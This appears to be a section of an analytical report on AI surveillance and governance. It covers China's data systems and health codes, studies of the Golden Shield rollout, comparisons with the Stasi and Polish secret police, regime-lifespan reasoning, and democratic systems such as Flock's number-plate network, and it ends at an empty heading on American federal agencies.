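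## How does AI surveillance change the way a government rules?

Rulers depend on information from officials, who have reasons to lie. A mayor whose promotion depends on calm streets may leave a riot out of his report. Cameras and sensors could let a central government see the streets for itself, although software that learns from false reports may mislead it. Surveillance can also change how much a government spends on keeping people content, and it shifts power from the officials who apply a rule to the people who write it into software.

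### Looking past local officials

Auditing every official is expensive, so rulers often judge them by statistics such as economic growth. *Juking the Stats*, a study of China, explains that this gives officials a reason to manipulate the figures. Chinese leaders hope to avoid this with "one-screen governance", in which one display combines data from many agencies and places. According to *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (Weber, 2025), the region around Beijing, with about 109 million people, was the first to share such data across provincial borders. The region around Shanghai, with 174 million, has followed. Information from Tibet still passes through several layers of officials before it reaches the capital.

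The best evidence that automated monitoring can keep officials from falsifying data comes from air pollution, and it involves no AI. China automated its air monitors because it suspected local officials of tampering with the readings. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared readings from just before and after each city's switch. Reported levels of PM10, particles small enough to inhale, rose by 35 percent immediately and stayed higher. Actual pollution is unlikely to have risen that much on the day each city switched, so the old figures had probably been about a quarter too low.

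Discontent is harder to measure than dust, because people can hide it and officials can't simply check one reading against a second instrument, as they can with dust. A camera can show Beijing that a crowd has gathered, but somebody still has to judge why it is there and what it may do next. In 2024, tens of thousands of students in Henan province began cycling 65 kilometres overnight from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng, many of them flying the national flag. Weber writes that the authorities could watch the rides for weeks with AI, drones and cameras, and that events still shocked them.

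Officials also learn to produce whatever a dashboard counts. In China, the burden of reporting through government apps is called "fingertip formalism". The Communist Party's main newspaper gave it top billing in April 2024, according to China Media Project's *Fingertip Formalism* (2024). Lyu Dewen, a sociologist at Wuhan University, told China Daily that some departments introduced rankings to raise the use of their apps. Some apps required officials to upload a photograph before they could continue, although a photograph is weak evidence that they did the work.

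The government has tried repeatedly to stop this. A December 2023 directive objected to departments using apps to evaluate officials or show off how digital they were, Zhang reported in the South China Morning Post. In July 2025, investigators criticised the city of Suihua, where the police had built a complicated assessment system that added to local officials' work, according to China Daily. Further measures to merge or close little-used apps followed in 2026, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Government Mobile Apps Get Standardized* (2026).

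### How AI could deepen a ruler's errors

Farrell and colleagues argue in *Spirals of Delusion* that machine learning can make the information problem worse. Software that learns from officials' false records repeats the errors in them, and the government then acts on the software's results. Those actions shape the next set of records, which seem to confirm the software's results.

For example, two districts may have the same number of wage disputes, but officials record half of the disputes inspectors find in the first and only a quarter in the second. If both start with the same number of inspectors, the first district reports twice as many disputes. Software then sends the first district twice as many inspectors as the second, so the next year it reports four times as many disputes, and the year after that eight times as many. The second district looks calmer every year although nothing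 there has improved. This assumes that twice as many inspectors find twice as many disputes, which would stop being true once they had found most of them.

Democracies can fall into the same loop, but workers in a democracy's second district could complain to a newspaper, sue or vote against the mayor. Farrell and colleagues argue that autocracies have fewer ways to discover such errors, and that officials who share the software's prejudices may not notice them.

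Their essay cites an example from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. China had built an online system for reporting diseases after the SARS outbreak of 2003, but officials in Wuhan didn't use it. They punished a doctor who had warned of a SARS-like illness, and kept reporting no new cases until important local political meetings were over. This is good evidence that officials can defeat a digital reporting system, but it doesn't show that machine learning makes the damage worse. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, himself describes the essay's arguments as "plausibility claims".

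Accurate information may also fail to reach a ruler who has surrounded himself with flatterers. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* models how this could happen. Repression makes the ruler safer for now but makes losing power later worse for him, so he chooses loyal subordinates over competent ones. They make worse decisions, and better surveillance tools would not make them more willing to admit this to him.

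### Preference falsification

Citizens mislead rulers too, through what Kuran calls preference falsification. Someone who wants the mayor gone may praise him online because her employer reads her posts.

If d is the share of people who are discontented and r is the share of them who dare to say so, the share who complain is d × r. The government can count complaints, but it can't tell from the count alone whether many people are discontented and few of them dare to say so, or few are discontented and most of them speak up.

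| Discontented | Share of them who say so | Complaints the government sees |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 50% | 3% |
| 30% | 10% | 3% |
| 60% | 5% | 3% |

With a random sample of 1,000 people, the government would estimate that between about 2 and 4 percent complain. With ten million people, it would know the share to within about a hundredth of a percentage point. It still could not tell which row of the table it was in, because more data of the same kind make the estimate of the product of d and r more precise without separating the two.

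Hidden discontent can also surface suddenly. Suppose each of ten factory workers will join a strike once enough others have. The first needs no others, the second needs one, the third needs two, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. When the first worker walks out, all the others follow. If the second worker had needed two others instead of one, the first would have struck alone. The factory looks equally quiet the day before in both cases, and even the workers may not know whether a strike would spread.

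To get around this problem, a government needs evidence less distorted by fear. Farrell notes that autocracies set up petition systems and run opinion polls whose results only officials may read. Purchases and web searches may also help, since people don't usually shop or search to appear loyal. But once people learn that the state reads their searches, they have a reason to censor those too.

Eddie Yang, a political scientist, tested how much censored data harms software that scores posts for political sensitivity. According to Farrell, Yang used 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and a model built by a Chinese company. Training the model on more censored posts barely improved its accuracy, but training it on Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people could write more freely, improved it significantly. Yang reports in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*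 that accuracy falls as repression rises, especially during political crises, when censors most need it.

The experiment measured how well software recognises sensitive posts, so it supports the argument about rulers' knowledge only indirectly. It also suggests that censors could partly solve their problem by using data from democracies. *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, by Yang and Roberts, warns that such data can help AI that autocracies use for repression. This help is limited because coded language on Chinese platforms may not resemble posts on Western ones (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

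### Whom a ruler needs to please

A government may be able to find the few people who would organise a protest even if it can't tell how many people are unhappy. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) argues that this ability changes how an autocracy treats everyone else.

Xu divides a regime's opponents into radicals, who are likely to organise protests, and moderates, who might join them. A ruler who knows who the radicals are can harass or jail them. A ruler who doesn't know can instead spend money on welfare and other public goods, so that the moderates stay at home and the radicals have too few followers. This strategy, which Xu calls co-optation, is expensive because the spending also benefits people who would never have protested.

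Some invented numbers show how better information changes the choice. Suppose an uprising would cost the ruler 100 million yuan, and preventing it with public services would cost 40 million. Looking for organisers costs 10 million and prevents the uprising with probability p, so the expected cost of repression in millions is

10 + 100 × (1 − p)

If informers find the organisers half the time (p = 0.5), repression costs 60 million and providing services is cheaper. If software raises p to 0.9, repression costs only 20 million. The ruler switches from services to repression once p passes 0.7, and people who never opposed him also lose their clinics.

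Xu tested the theory on about 2,860 Chinese counties, using the rollout of the Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance programme. Its first phase built population databases, tools for monitoring the internet, and scanners that recorded identity cards at hotels and stations. When someone on a blacklist booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police. About 40 prefectures had completed this phase by 2005, while some 280 finished later. Xu compared how spending changed in the two groups, a method called difference-in-differences. This removes the effect of lasting differences between places, provided that spending in both groups would have followed the same trend without the programme.

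Public security spending rose 11.6 percent more in the counties that finished early. A second model, which accounts for each county's spending in the previous year, puts the difference at 3.6 percent, and Xu treats the two figures as upper and lower bounds. A third method, which gives more weight to late counties with a similar history, puts it at 6.9 percent. The next table shows Xu's estimates for several parts of the budget.

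| Annual county spending | Change in early counties, relative to the others |
|---|---|
| Public security | 28.8 million yuan more |
| Welfare | 30.7 million yuan less |
| Agriculture | 9.9 million yuan less |
| Education | 4.3 million yuan less, not distinguishable from zero |

"Less" here means that spending grew more slowly than in other counties, not necessarily that it fell. Xu rejects the explanation that police budgets simply took money from welfare, because the reductions add up to about 60 percent more than the rise in security spending. Without education, where the estimate could be zero, they add up to about 40 percent more.

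The second phase of the project added street cameras in 660 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012. Xu counted political prisoners using a database kept by a US congressional commission. Pilot counties detained 0.095 more political prisoners a year than they otherwise would have, compared with an average of 0.13 per county. This is a large relative increase, but it amounts to about one extra known prisoner per county every ten years, or around 63 a year across all pilot counties. The true number is probably higher, since human rights groups never learn of some detentions.

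### Does Xu's evidence support the theory?

The evidence that surveillance increased repression is fairly good. Before the cameras arrived, the last and largest group of pilot counties had almost the same trend in political prisoners as counties that never took part. Past arrests did not predict which counties the government chose, and the result held when Xu left out Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang. By 2017, the gap between pilot counties and the others had closed. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that dissidents had learned to hide, but could not test either explanation.

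The spending results are less certain. Xu identified the early prefectures from awards the government gave for excellent work on the project, and police forces that win such awards may also be good at getting funding. The spending data end in 2007, only two years after the first phase. Security budgets also pay for courts and ordinary policing, so a county could spend more on security without repressing more dissidents.

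The evidence that cameras reduced public goods is weaker still. Pilot counties had 2.4 percent fewer hospital beds than expected, but there was no clear effect on the number of welfare centres, beds in them, or pupils in school. The largest differences were in harvests, which were 4.7 percent smaller for grain and about 11 percent smaller for oil crops. Xu treats harvests as a sign of government support for farming. But a growing town might both install cameras and build on its fields, and Xu's controls for population and industry may not fully capture that growth.

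Most of the equipment was also older than today's AI. The first phase was mainly databases and scanners, and the camera networks gained face recognition later. If Xu is right, a government needs only moderately good information about individuals to start making this trade, and better software should strengthen the incentive, though the study does not measure by how much.

Xu and Farrell seem to disagree about whether surveillance solves the dictator's information problem because they mean different kinds of information. For example, the police can stop a known petitioner at the station without knowing whether the other passengers support the government. Xu also accepts that preventive repression may make people hide their views more carefully, and expects rulers to conceal much of the repression for that reason.

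A government with a list of its opponents can also punish them without imprisoning them. Xu cites a case from Venezuela in which the government did this without AI, using a list and officials willing to act on it. Hugo Chávez's government identified several million voters who had tried to remove him from office, and in 2004 it distributed their names throughout the bureaucracy in an easy-to-use program called Maisanta. These voters' earnings fell by 5 percent and their employment rate fell by 1.3 percentage points.

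### Health codes and the power to set categories

Automation removes some of the favouritism and some of the mercy from enforcement. A guard who checks paper passes may let a man with the wrong pass take his daughter to hospital, and tell nobody. An automatic gate opens only for people in the right category, and a guard standing beside it may be afraid to override it because the system records what he does.

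During the pandemic, China's health codes could confine someone to her home by turning red. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that people received red codes and went into quarantine with no clear explanation and no workable way to appeal. Some of the mistaken red codes resulted from the choice of threshold, since a system designed to miss few infections will confine many healthy people.

Anyone who could change a code's colour gained the discretion that the guard had lost. Local officials in Henan reportedly turned bank depositors' health codes red to stop a protest. The depositors did not have to be infected or accused of a crime, and no court had to approve the change. Station staff did not need to know they were helping to stop a protest, because to them a red code meant a health risk.

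Officials could have abused a paper system too, for example by telling guards to turn back anyone with a Henan bank book. But they would have had to give the order to many people, any of whom might have refused or leaked it. With the health code, a few people with access to the database could block the same group.

Newer systems could apply such decisions to more of daily life. In March 2025 the computer company Lenovo introduced a city management system that can carry out decisions as well as suggest them, and chose the Chinese cities of Yichang and Wuyishan to try it first. Weber describes a possible future in which linked AI agents cancel a dissident's train booking or block her taxi payments while still letting her buy food. Chinese police describe their own rule as "digital assistants, not digital deciders", and in Yichang and Wuyishan people still set the goals and approve crucial decisions.

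Central control also creates a political risk for the national leadership. Chinese security agencies have long tolerated complaints about local officials because these complaints draw anger away from national leaders. Weber expects it to become harder to deflect anger this way if Beijing can see every street, since people may ask why a government that knows about their problem has done nothing.

### What governments and the public gain

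Surveillance systems help the police solve crimes. Police in Hong Kong and London credit cameras with many arrests, and software can search recordings from thousands of cameras for a green hoodie or a particular car. These examples are good evidence that the tools find people, but weaker evidence that they make streets safer, because they don't show how many suspects the police would have caught anyway or how many crimes the cameras prevented.

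There is less evidence on services. In Hangzhou, a system called City Brain GPT answers residents' questions about administrative matters. A chatbot can answer politely at any hour, but Weber gives no figures on how often its answers are right or whether people get permits sooner. The campaign against fingertip formalism suggests that many government apps were of little use to the public.

Automation can also reduce petty corruption. A driver can't bribe a speed camera, and an official who never meets an applicant has fewer chances to ask for money. Automation can also make it harder for officials to falsify data, and the air monitors are the best measured case of this. Greenstone and colleagues found that online searches for face masks and air filters rose after the switch to automated monitors, so people seem to have used the more accurate readings to protect themselves. But the Henan case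 shows that corruption can move to whoever controls the database, and a bribe to change one entry might be worth more than a bribe to a guard.

Many people in China accept digital surveillance, or say that they do. Xu (2022) ran an experiment comparing digital surveillance with surveillance by people, and checked the results against a national survey and the aftermath of a 2015 explosion in Tianjin. Both kinds deterred people from taking part in politics. Xu concludes that digital surveillance can spread quickly without much public resistance because it feels less intrusive. It doesn't require anyone to befriend the person being watched and then betray her, as an informer must. Carrozza and colleagues suggest that it may still harm the government, because constant monitoring and censorship may slowly wear away trust.

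Support also depends on what people think surveillance is for. In *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, Chen and Zhan (2025) ran two survey experiments with more than 2,000 people in China, asking about four increasingly intrusive measures, starting with street cameras. Everyone read about the benefits, and some also read about how the state aims to use surveillance for control, such as by monitoring the whole population. Chen and Zhan argue that people weigh the risks and benefits of each measure, and may accept one but reject another when the risks become more obvious. This makes answers to a general question such as "Do you support surveillance?" hard to interpret.

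Surveillance may also make people follow everyday rules more closely. In *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, Chen and Zhan attribute this to people watching themselves and one another, without direct coercion. They argue that the effect fades as people get used to the cameras and reconsider how likely they are to get into trouble.

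## Where do comparisons with historical autocracies fail?

Writers who warn about AI surveillance often compare it with the Stasi. CNAS's *The Digital Dictators* (2020) argues that new technologies rival the Stasi's methods and may improve on them, partly because software needs no salary to read people's messages or follow their movements. The comparison shows how much cheaper it has become to watch people, but it is less useful for understanding what informers did besides watching, or why East Germany and the Soviet Union collapsed.

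### How large was the Stasi?

By 1988 the Stasi had about 91,000 full-time employees and 189,000 informers, according to BStU, the agency that kept its files after German reunification. East Germany had about 16 million people, or roughly one full-time Stasi employee for every 175 people. Bundesarchiv's *The Unofficial Collaborators (IM) of the MfS* gives a ratio of about one informer for every 90 citizens.

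Other counts differ slightly. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reports that the usual estimate was 174,000 informers until the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs raised it to 189,000. The two estimates may cover much the same network, since Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of Stasi documents, places 173,000 of the 189,000 in counter-intelligence units. Another historian, Ilko-Sascha Kowalczuk, questioned the higher figure in 2013. Some people may appear in the files twice under different cover names, and others never reported anything.

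CNAS repeats accounts that the Stasi had between 500,000 and two million informers. Müller-Enbergs estimated that 620,000 people informed for the Stasi over its whole existence, so the lower number may be a total of everyone who ever served. The archive's figures don't support the figure of two million. That many informers would have been one East German in eight, and using the number as a baseline would greatly exaggerate how much labour software saves by doing the same job.

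### What informers could do that cameras cannot

Informers belonged to the groups they reported on. According to the Bundesarchiv, they infiltrated the opposition, passed on intimate details about friends and colleagues, and took part in what the Stasi called "psychic demolition". One common method was to spread a distorted story about someone, with enough truth in it to sound plausible, until the person's friends became suspicious.

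Suppose eight people meet in a church hall to discuss pollution. A camera across the street can show who came, and a hidden microphone can record their plans. An informer in the room can also talk them out of a petition, start a quarrel about money, or hint that the organiser works for the Stasi. The group may then break up without any arrests, and its members may never learn why.

Some informers rose to the top of the opposition. Chronik der Wende's *The Fall of the Wall* names two from the upheaval of 1989 and 1990: Wolfgang Schnur, chair of the new party Democratic Awakening, and Ibrahim Böhme, chair of the eastern Social Democrats. Software could search a person's messages for true details to build a rumour on, but the agency would still need someone the group trusts to spread it, or an online persona convincing enough to win that trust.

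### Lasting damage in East Germany

*The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) tested whether Stasi informers did lasting harm. A simple comparison of counties with more and fewer informers could mislead, because the Stasi may have recruited more of them where people already distrusted the state or one another.

To get around this, the researchers compared neighbouring counties on either side of a district border. These counties had the same laws, because Berlin made nearly all policy, but often had different numbers of informers, because each of the Stasi's district offices decided for itself how to secure its territory. To exclude purely local reasons for recruiting, the researchers used only the part of each county's informer density that they could predict from the rest of its district. They then followed people in a survey that began in East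 Germany in June 1990, and classified them by where they had lived in 1989, even if they later moved.

The average county had 38 active informers per 10,000 people, with a standard deviation of 14. The table shows the estimated effect of 14 more informers per 10,000 people.

| Outcome after reunification | Effect of 14 more informers per 10,000 people |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | 0.10 standard deviations lower |
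| Share of people intending to vote | 4.5 percentage points lower |
| Share of time spent unemployed | 1.4 percentage points higher |
| Chance of becoming self-employed | 1.6 percentage points lower |
| Monthly income of people in work | €84 lower |

The effect on trust is small, but the survey measured it in 2003 and 2008, up to nineteen years after the Berlin Wall opened. The loss of income is about as large as expected from 0.6 fewer years of schooling.

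The design is strong for a historical study. Within the pairs, informer numbers showed no clear relation to turnout, unemployment and other local conditions before the Second World War, although a test with only 102 observations could have missed moderate differences. The estimates compare more informers with fewer, so they don't show what East Germany would have been like with none. They also include the effects of whatever tended to accompany a dense network of informers, such as blocked careers and trouble for relatives.

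The German figures are a poor guide to the effects of cameras. Much of the damage probably came from betrayal, since anyone's friend, doctor or pastor might have been an informer, and cameras don't involve that kind of betrayal. Cameras could still reduce trust in the state, but nobody has yet followed people for two decades to find out.

### Secret police and protest in Poland

Being watched by other people may also make people angry enough to resist. In *Does State Repression Spark Protests?*, Hager and Krakowski (2024) corrected their own influential study of this question. They had used records of where secret police officers worked in the 297 municipalities of Upper Silesia, an industrial region of communist Poland. They counted 276 protests linked to the trade union Solidarność between 1980 and 1986, and measured sabotage by how little people produced on Saturday shifts that were voluntary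 in name only. Places with more officers had more protests and less sabotage.

The police may have sent officers to places where they expected protest, so the researchers used the history of the Catholic Church to account for this. In the regime's early years, the secret police pressured some priests into spying, and these priests helped them recruit more informers. The Church, which opposed the regime, decided where priests served, so whether a town had a priest the police could compromise was largely a matter of chance.

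In the original study, the researchers used only the differences in police numbers that these priests predicted, and accounted for local conditions. They found that one more officer raised protest by 0.15 standard deviations. But they had included their control variables in only one of the method's two stages. After they corrected this, the effect fell to 0.04, with a margin of error from about −0.06 to 0.14. The reduction in sabotage remained clear. The evidence that secret police provoked protest now comes mainly from the simpler comparisons and from what dissidents remembered.

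Those memories suggest two ways it could have happened. In 62 testimonies, anger was the emotion most closely associated with surveillance. Some dissidents also resisted openly to prove that they were not informers. Kazimierz Świtoń joined a public hunger strike before an opposition group would accept him. But people who became dissidents are more likely to remember anger than people who were too frightened to act. The researchers expect digital surveillance to provoke less resistance, because people notice it less and it does not make them suspect one another, but they call this speculative.

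### What the comparison understates

The Stasi could listen to only as much as its staff had time for. Lichter and colleagues cite a figure of two million tapped telephone conversations. If each lasted five minutes, one person working full time would need about 83 years to listen to all 167,000 hours. At the assumed price of five cents an hour, software could transcribe them all for about $8,300. A state can now process the calls of people it has no reason to suspect, provided it can record them. The earlier estimate for reading everything that 16 million people write and say supports the same conclusion.

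The Stasi's archive was also much harder to search than a digital one. An officer could fetch the paper file on a named person, but he could not find out who had visited a particular flat in 1983 unless a clerk had indexed the visits. Officials can search a digital archive for things that nobody had thought to look for when the state collected the data. With better software, they can also learn more from old records, for example by finding veiled criticism in stored messages that the keyword filters of 2015 missed.

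Digital records can also be harder to destroy. In late 1989 the Stasi destroyed some of its files before protesters occupied its offices. A database may have copies in several buildings, so a government that promised to delete it would have trouble proving that it had. The next government might inherit the data without having promised to delete it.

Private companies now collect much of what a secret police force would want to know. The Stasi had to gather most of its information itself. CNAS notes that the Stasi even posted officers in post offices to open letters. Today, phone companies, shops and social networks record people's movements, purchases and friendships for their own reasons, so a state that becomes interested in someone can start with years of records. But the state depends on these companies, and it may get nothing from a foreign one that refuses to cooperate.

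### Leipzig and Moscow

Past autocracies also depended on people who could refuse orders. In Leipzig on 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched against the East German government. Thousands of police, soldiers and factory militiamen stood ready, and many marchers feared a massacre like the one in Beijing that June. The conductor Kurt Masur and three local party secretaries joined a public appeal for calm. Helmut Hackenberg, the district's acting party leader, had no clear order from Berlin and decided not to stop the march, and the Wall opened a month later.

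In Moscow in August 1991, the head of the KGB, the Soviet security service, joined the defence and interior ministers in trying to seize power from Mikhail Gorbachev. The plotters therefore controlled the surveillance system, and they knew where their main opponent, the Russian president Boris Yeltsin, was. KGB special forces surrounded his country house on the first morning, but nobody ordered them to arrest him, and he reached the parliament building. Some tank crews joined him, special forces officers opposed an assault on the building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

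Suppose an order to fire on a crowd has to pass through ten people, each with a 5 percent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. If machines reduce the chain to two people, the chance rises to about 90 percent. In practice, a soldier who sees others refuse is more likely to refuse himself, so a complete breakdown of obedience is more likely than it would be if each person decided independently.

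Surveillance software matches faces whatever the purpose, whereas soldiers or police might refuse an order out of conscience or because they have relatives in the crowd. A ruler can also use it to search officers' messages for signs of disloyalty, which could discourage refusals like those that decided events in Leipzig and Moscow. However, the software works for anyone with access, so officials who run a camera network can still use it if they change sides. They can also leak what it does, as the documents from Xinjiang show.

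### What the comparison overstates

East Germany also shows how little a well-informed secret police may help a government in a crisis. The Stasi, then three years old, failed to foresee the country's first mass uprising in June 1953, and Soviet tanks put it down. The Stasi then grew for decades and was close to its largest size in 1989, but this time Soviet troops stayed in their barracks and the government fell.

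The Stasi may still have prevented many smaller protests and helped the East German government last as long as it did, but control of the border probably mattered more at the decisive moments. About 2.7 million people, a fifth of the population, left between 1949 and 1961. After the government built the Wall, only about 0.1 percent left each year. When Hungary opened its border with Austria in 1989, thousands of East Germans left that way, and the Stasi's surveillance could not close that border again.

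Putting down an uprising still requires people willing to use force. Iran's government survived the protests of January 2026 by killing thousands, and Anastasopoulos and Lian write that it relied partly on foreign Shia militias. Foreign fighters may be less likely than local soldiers to see friends or neighbours in the crowd.

### China's informers

Even China, with its enormous camera networks, relies heavily on informers. WBUR (2024) reports that China's domestic security spending rose twenty-fourfold between 1991 and 2020. In his book *The Sentinel State*, the political scientist Minxin Pei argues that the system still depends mainly on labour and organisation. In an interview with China Leadership Monitor, he estimates that the most common type of informer makes up 0.7 to 1.1 percent of the population, or 9.8 to 15.4 million people. The estimate is close to the Stasi's ratio and excludes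 the more specialised informers whom the police recruit.

*Minxin Pei on China’s Surveillance State* (Cheung, 2024) quotes Pei's finding that only about 3 percent of what these informers report concerns political enemies, such as a known dissident or a member of Falun Gong. The rest covers what is going on in society and where trouble may be developing. The police run a separate network. In Shaanxi province, about 10 percent of its members infiltrated suspected gangs, dissident groups and underground churches, 40 percent watched places such as stations and libraries, and the other half passed on whatever they heard.

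The Communist Party also spreads surveillance work among the police, universities, state companies and neighbourhood committees, according to Pei. Party bodies called political-legal committees oversee domestic security at every level of government, and he says no communist regime in the Soviet bloc had a similar bureaucracy. Because so many organisations share the work, China needs relatively few secret police. At East Germany's ratio of secret police to population, it would need about 8.5 million, but it has only about two million uniformed police officers of all kinds.

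Following people closely takes so much labour that the state can do it to only a few. Pei estimates that 7.3 to 12.7 million people are on two national watchlists. Around politically sensitive dates, local authorities may assign five people to watch one important target. At that rate, all two million police officers could watch only 400,000 people, or about 3 to 5 percent of those listed. Pei expects the system to come under severe strain if the share of the population it has to watch rises from 1 to 2 percent.

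Decisions can also be slow. Pei says that the White Paper protests of November 2022 caught the leadership by surprise on a Saturday, when many officials were off duty. Officials in Shanghai waited for instructions from Beijing, and faster face recognition would not have shortened that wait. By waiting, they missed the first hours, when a crackdown would have been most likely to discourage imitators.

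Pei's evidence comes mainly from yearbooks that local governments publish. These include some facts about informers, but the details of the high-tech systems are secret, as he acknowledges, so his sources may make human surveillance look more important than it is. He also says people can easily defeat the technology by wearing a mask or wrapping their phone in foil. That is too optimistic for a place like Xinjiang, where officials went looking for people whose phones had disappeared from the network.

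Pei still considers China's surveillance far more effective than the Stasi's because of its technology. In his example, police in Shanghai can locate a traveller from Beijing as soon as she turns on her phone. But he argues that the technology works best with an organisation that can act on the information it collects, and other autocracies cannot import an organisation like the Chinese Communist Party along with the cameras. The equipment is also expensive to maintain. Dusty cameras need constant cleaning, and local governments pay about 85 percent of domestic security costs, so Pei expects an economic slump to damage the high-tech part of the system first.

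### Can the lifespans of past regimes predict the future?

Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz compiled a widely used dataset of 280 autocratic regimes that held power at some time between 1946 and 2010. The dataset allows a regime to outlast its leaders, so it treats China as having had one regime since 1949. In earlier work, Geddes found that military regimes had lasted about nine years on average, regimes built around one person about 15, and single-party regimes about 23. The single-party average excludes regimes that foreign armies kept in power, including East Germany, the usual comparison for AI surveillance.

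These averages are a reasonable starting point, but they cannot show how much AI lengthens a regime's life. Suppose researchers follow five autocracies with advanced AI surveillance for eight years, and none of them falls. If such regimes normally had a 5 percent chance of falling each year, all five would have a 13 percent chance of surviving even if AI had no effect. For stable regimes with a 2 percent chance of falling each year, the chance that all five survive would be 45 percent. Rich and well-organised governments are also more able to buy the technology, and they might have lasted longer than other regimes even without it.

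Past collapses of autocracies were not independent of one another. Several communist governments in Eastern Europe fell within months of one another in 1989, largely because Moscow would no longer defend them. These collapses provide less evidence about what keeps an autocracy in power than the same number of unrelated ones would.

Researchers could improve predictions by separating the ways regimes fall. Geddes and her co-authors found that about half of all regime changes replaced one autocracy with another, and such changes often begin with soldiers or insiders rather than protesters. Suppose a regime has a 5 percent chance of falling each year: 2 percentage points from insiders, 2 from mass protest or lost elections, and 1 from foreign intervention. Its expected life is 1 / 0.05, or 20 years. If AI surveillance halved only the risk from protest and elections, the regime's expected life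 would rise to 25 years, and if it eliminated that risk, to about 33.

A regime would gain more by controlling insiders as well. Removing both risks would leave it with a 1 percent chance of falling each year and an expected life of 100 years. We can't tell from the records of past regimes whether AI could do this, because no ruler in the dataset had software that could read every official's messages. Pei thinks that only regime insiders pose a plausible threat to Xi Jinping's rule today. If AI could remove that threat for good, autocracy might become permanent, but cameras aimed at the public would play only a small part in that.

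### Then and now

| Feature | East Germany and the Soviet Union | States with AI surveillance | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading messages and calls | Staff could cover only a small share | Software can process most of what the state obtains | No, coverage can be far wider now |
| Searching old records | Mostly paper files under people's names | The state can ask new questions of old data | No |
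| Gathering data | The secret police did most of it | Companies record much of it for their own purposes | No |
| Breaking up groups from within | Informers did this | China still uses informers | Yes |
| Lasting damage to trust | More informers led to less trust | Nobody has measured this over decades | Unknown |
| Refusing to watch people | Officers and informers could hold back | Software keeps working, but its operators can leak or change sides | Partly |
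| Refusing to use force | Helped decide events in Leipzig and Moscow | Soldiers and police can still refuse | Yes, while force depends on people |
| Surviving a crisis | A well-informed secret police did not save the state | Governments still need money, allies and loyal forces | Largely |
| Length of rule | Many regimes, but often with shared causes of collapse | Few regimes and only a few years of data | Too early to tell |

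## What does AI surveillance do in democracies?

Police forces, welfare offices and immigration agencies in democracies use some of the same surveillance techniques as autocracies, but voters can remove a government that abuses surveillance, and courts can restrain it before the next election. Agencies have found dangerous offenders with these techniques but have also stopped innocent people. Democracies vary widely in how well they control these systems. Amsterdam dropped its welfare fraud model, London's police rewrote their rules for face recognition, and a private American camera network spread to thousands of cities under weak controls.

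### Six systems compared

Sania and colleagues followed six systems through ten stages: the original idea, public justification, procurement, design, links to other systems, testing, launch, oversight, built-in safeguards and current state. They treat authoritarianism as a set of practices as well as a type of government, so an elected government can also engage in it. They drew six characteristics of authoritarian rule from earlier research and looked for features of each system that support those characteristics. The table shows where they found such features. Lavender is a program that Israel's military used to recommend targets in Gaza.

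| Characteristic | Meaning | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Coercive capacity | The executive's control of force and threats | Flock (US), British face-recognition vans, Lavender, Xinjiang, Moscow |
| Accountability erosion | Missing or weakened oversight | Flock, British vans, Lavender, Moscow |
| Symbolic safeguards | Checks that exist but have little effect | Flock, Lavender |
| Information control | Control of information channels, including invasive monitoring | Xinjiang, Moscow |
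| Anticipatory repression | Coercion or intimidation in advance | Xinjiang, Moscow |
| Boundary control | Categories that exclude groups, especially minorities | Amsterdam, Lavender, Xinjiang |

Every system has at least one of the six characteristics, and four of them appear in a democracy. Sania and colleagues conclude that the type of government does not fully explain where the characteristics occur, and that a system can have them without advanced AI.

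The researchers' table shows more of a pattern than this conclusion suggests. Bernard (2026) points out in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* that information control and anticipatory repression appear only in the Chinese and Russian systems. If the researchers had assigned a characteristic to two of the six systems at random, the chance of picking exactly those two would be one in 15. The classification involves judgment, however. Flock's network seems to fit the definition of information control, which includes invasive monitoring, but the researchers did not classify it that way.

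The study can't show how common these features are in democracies. The researchers chose only six systems, all with enough public information in English, and collected most of their sources in July and August 2025. They looked only for features that enable authoritarian practices and left features that might prevent them for later work, so a system with strict courts and an active press around it could look much like one without them. The table also doesn't measure harm, which could range from an unnecessary check on someone's benefits with Amsterdam's model to someone's death with Lavender.

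Lavender also shows a limit of democratic control, because the people in Gaza whom the program marked could not vote out the government that used it. This limit applies however carefully analysts checked the targets, which is disputed. Investigative reporters found that analysts spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked only that he was male. The Israeli military says its analysts verify that targets meet the criteria of international law.

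### Flock's number-plate network

Flock Safety, an American company, sells number-plate cameras to police departments, businesses and homeowners' associations. Its cameras are in more than 6,000 cities, according to Sania and colleagues. The network connects to national databases, including an FBI list of stolen cars and wanted people. Such databases are often out of date. If a family recovers its stolen car but nobody updates the list, a camera alert can lead police to pursue the family.

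Flock's customers own the data their cameras collect. Homeowners' associations and businesses receive no legal training and generally face less oversight than a police force, and Flock cannot detect when a user abuses the system. Police officers must log a reason for each search, but investigations found the reasons were often vague. If the logged reason is only "investigation", an auditor can't tell a search for a kidnapper from an officer's search for his former wife.

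Some states restrict the sharing of license plate data with federal agencies, but federal agents can get around these laws by informally asking local police to run searches for them. Sania and colleagues cite a 2025 investigation by the news site CalMatters, which reported that California police had illegally shared plate data with federal immigration and border agencies. They also cite reports of police using Flock to watch protesters, and of a Texas officer who searched cameras across the country for a woman who had had an abortion.

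A network with so many owners is hard to shut down. If one town cancels its contract, its residents' cars still pass cameras owned by the next town, the shopping centre and the housing estate. Each owner can also blame someone else for misuse. Sania and colleagues argue that fragmented systems deserve as much attention as centralised ones. They found more technical detail about Xinjiang's policing platform than about Flock's, partly because investigators had reverse-engineered the Xinjiang app.

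### American federal agencies

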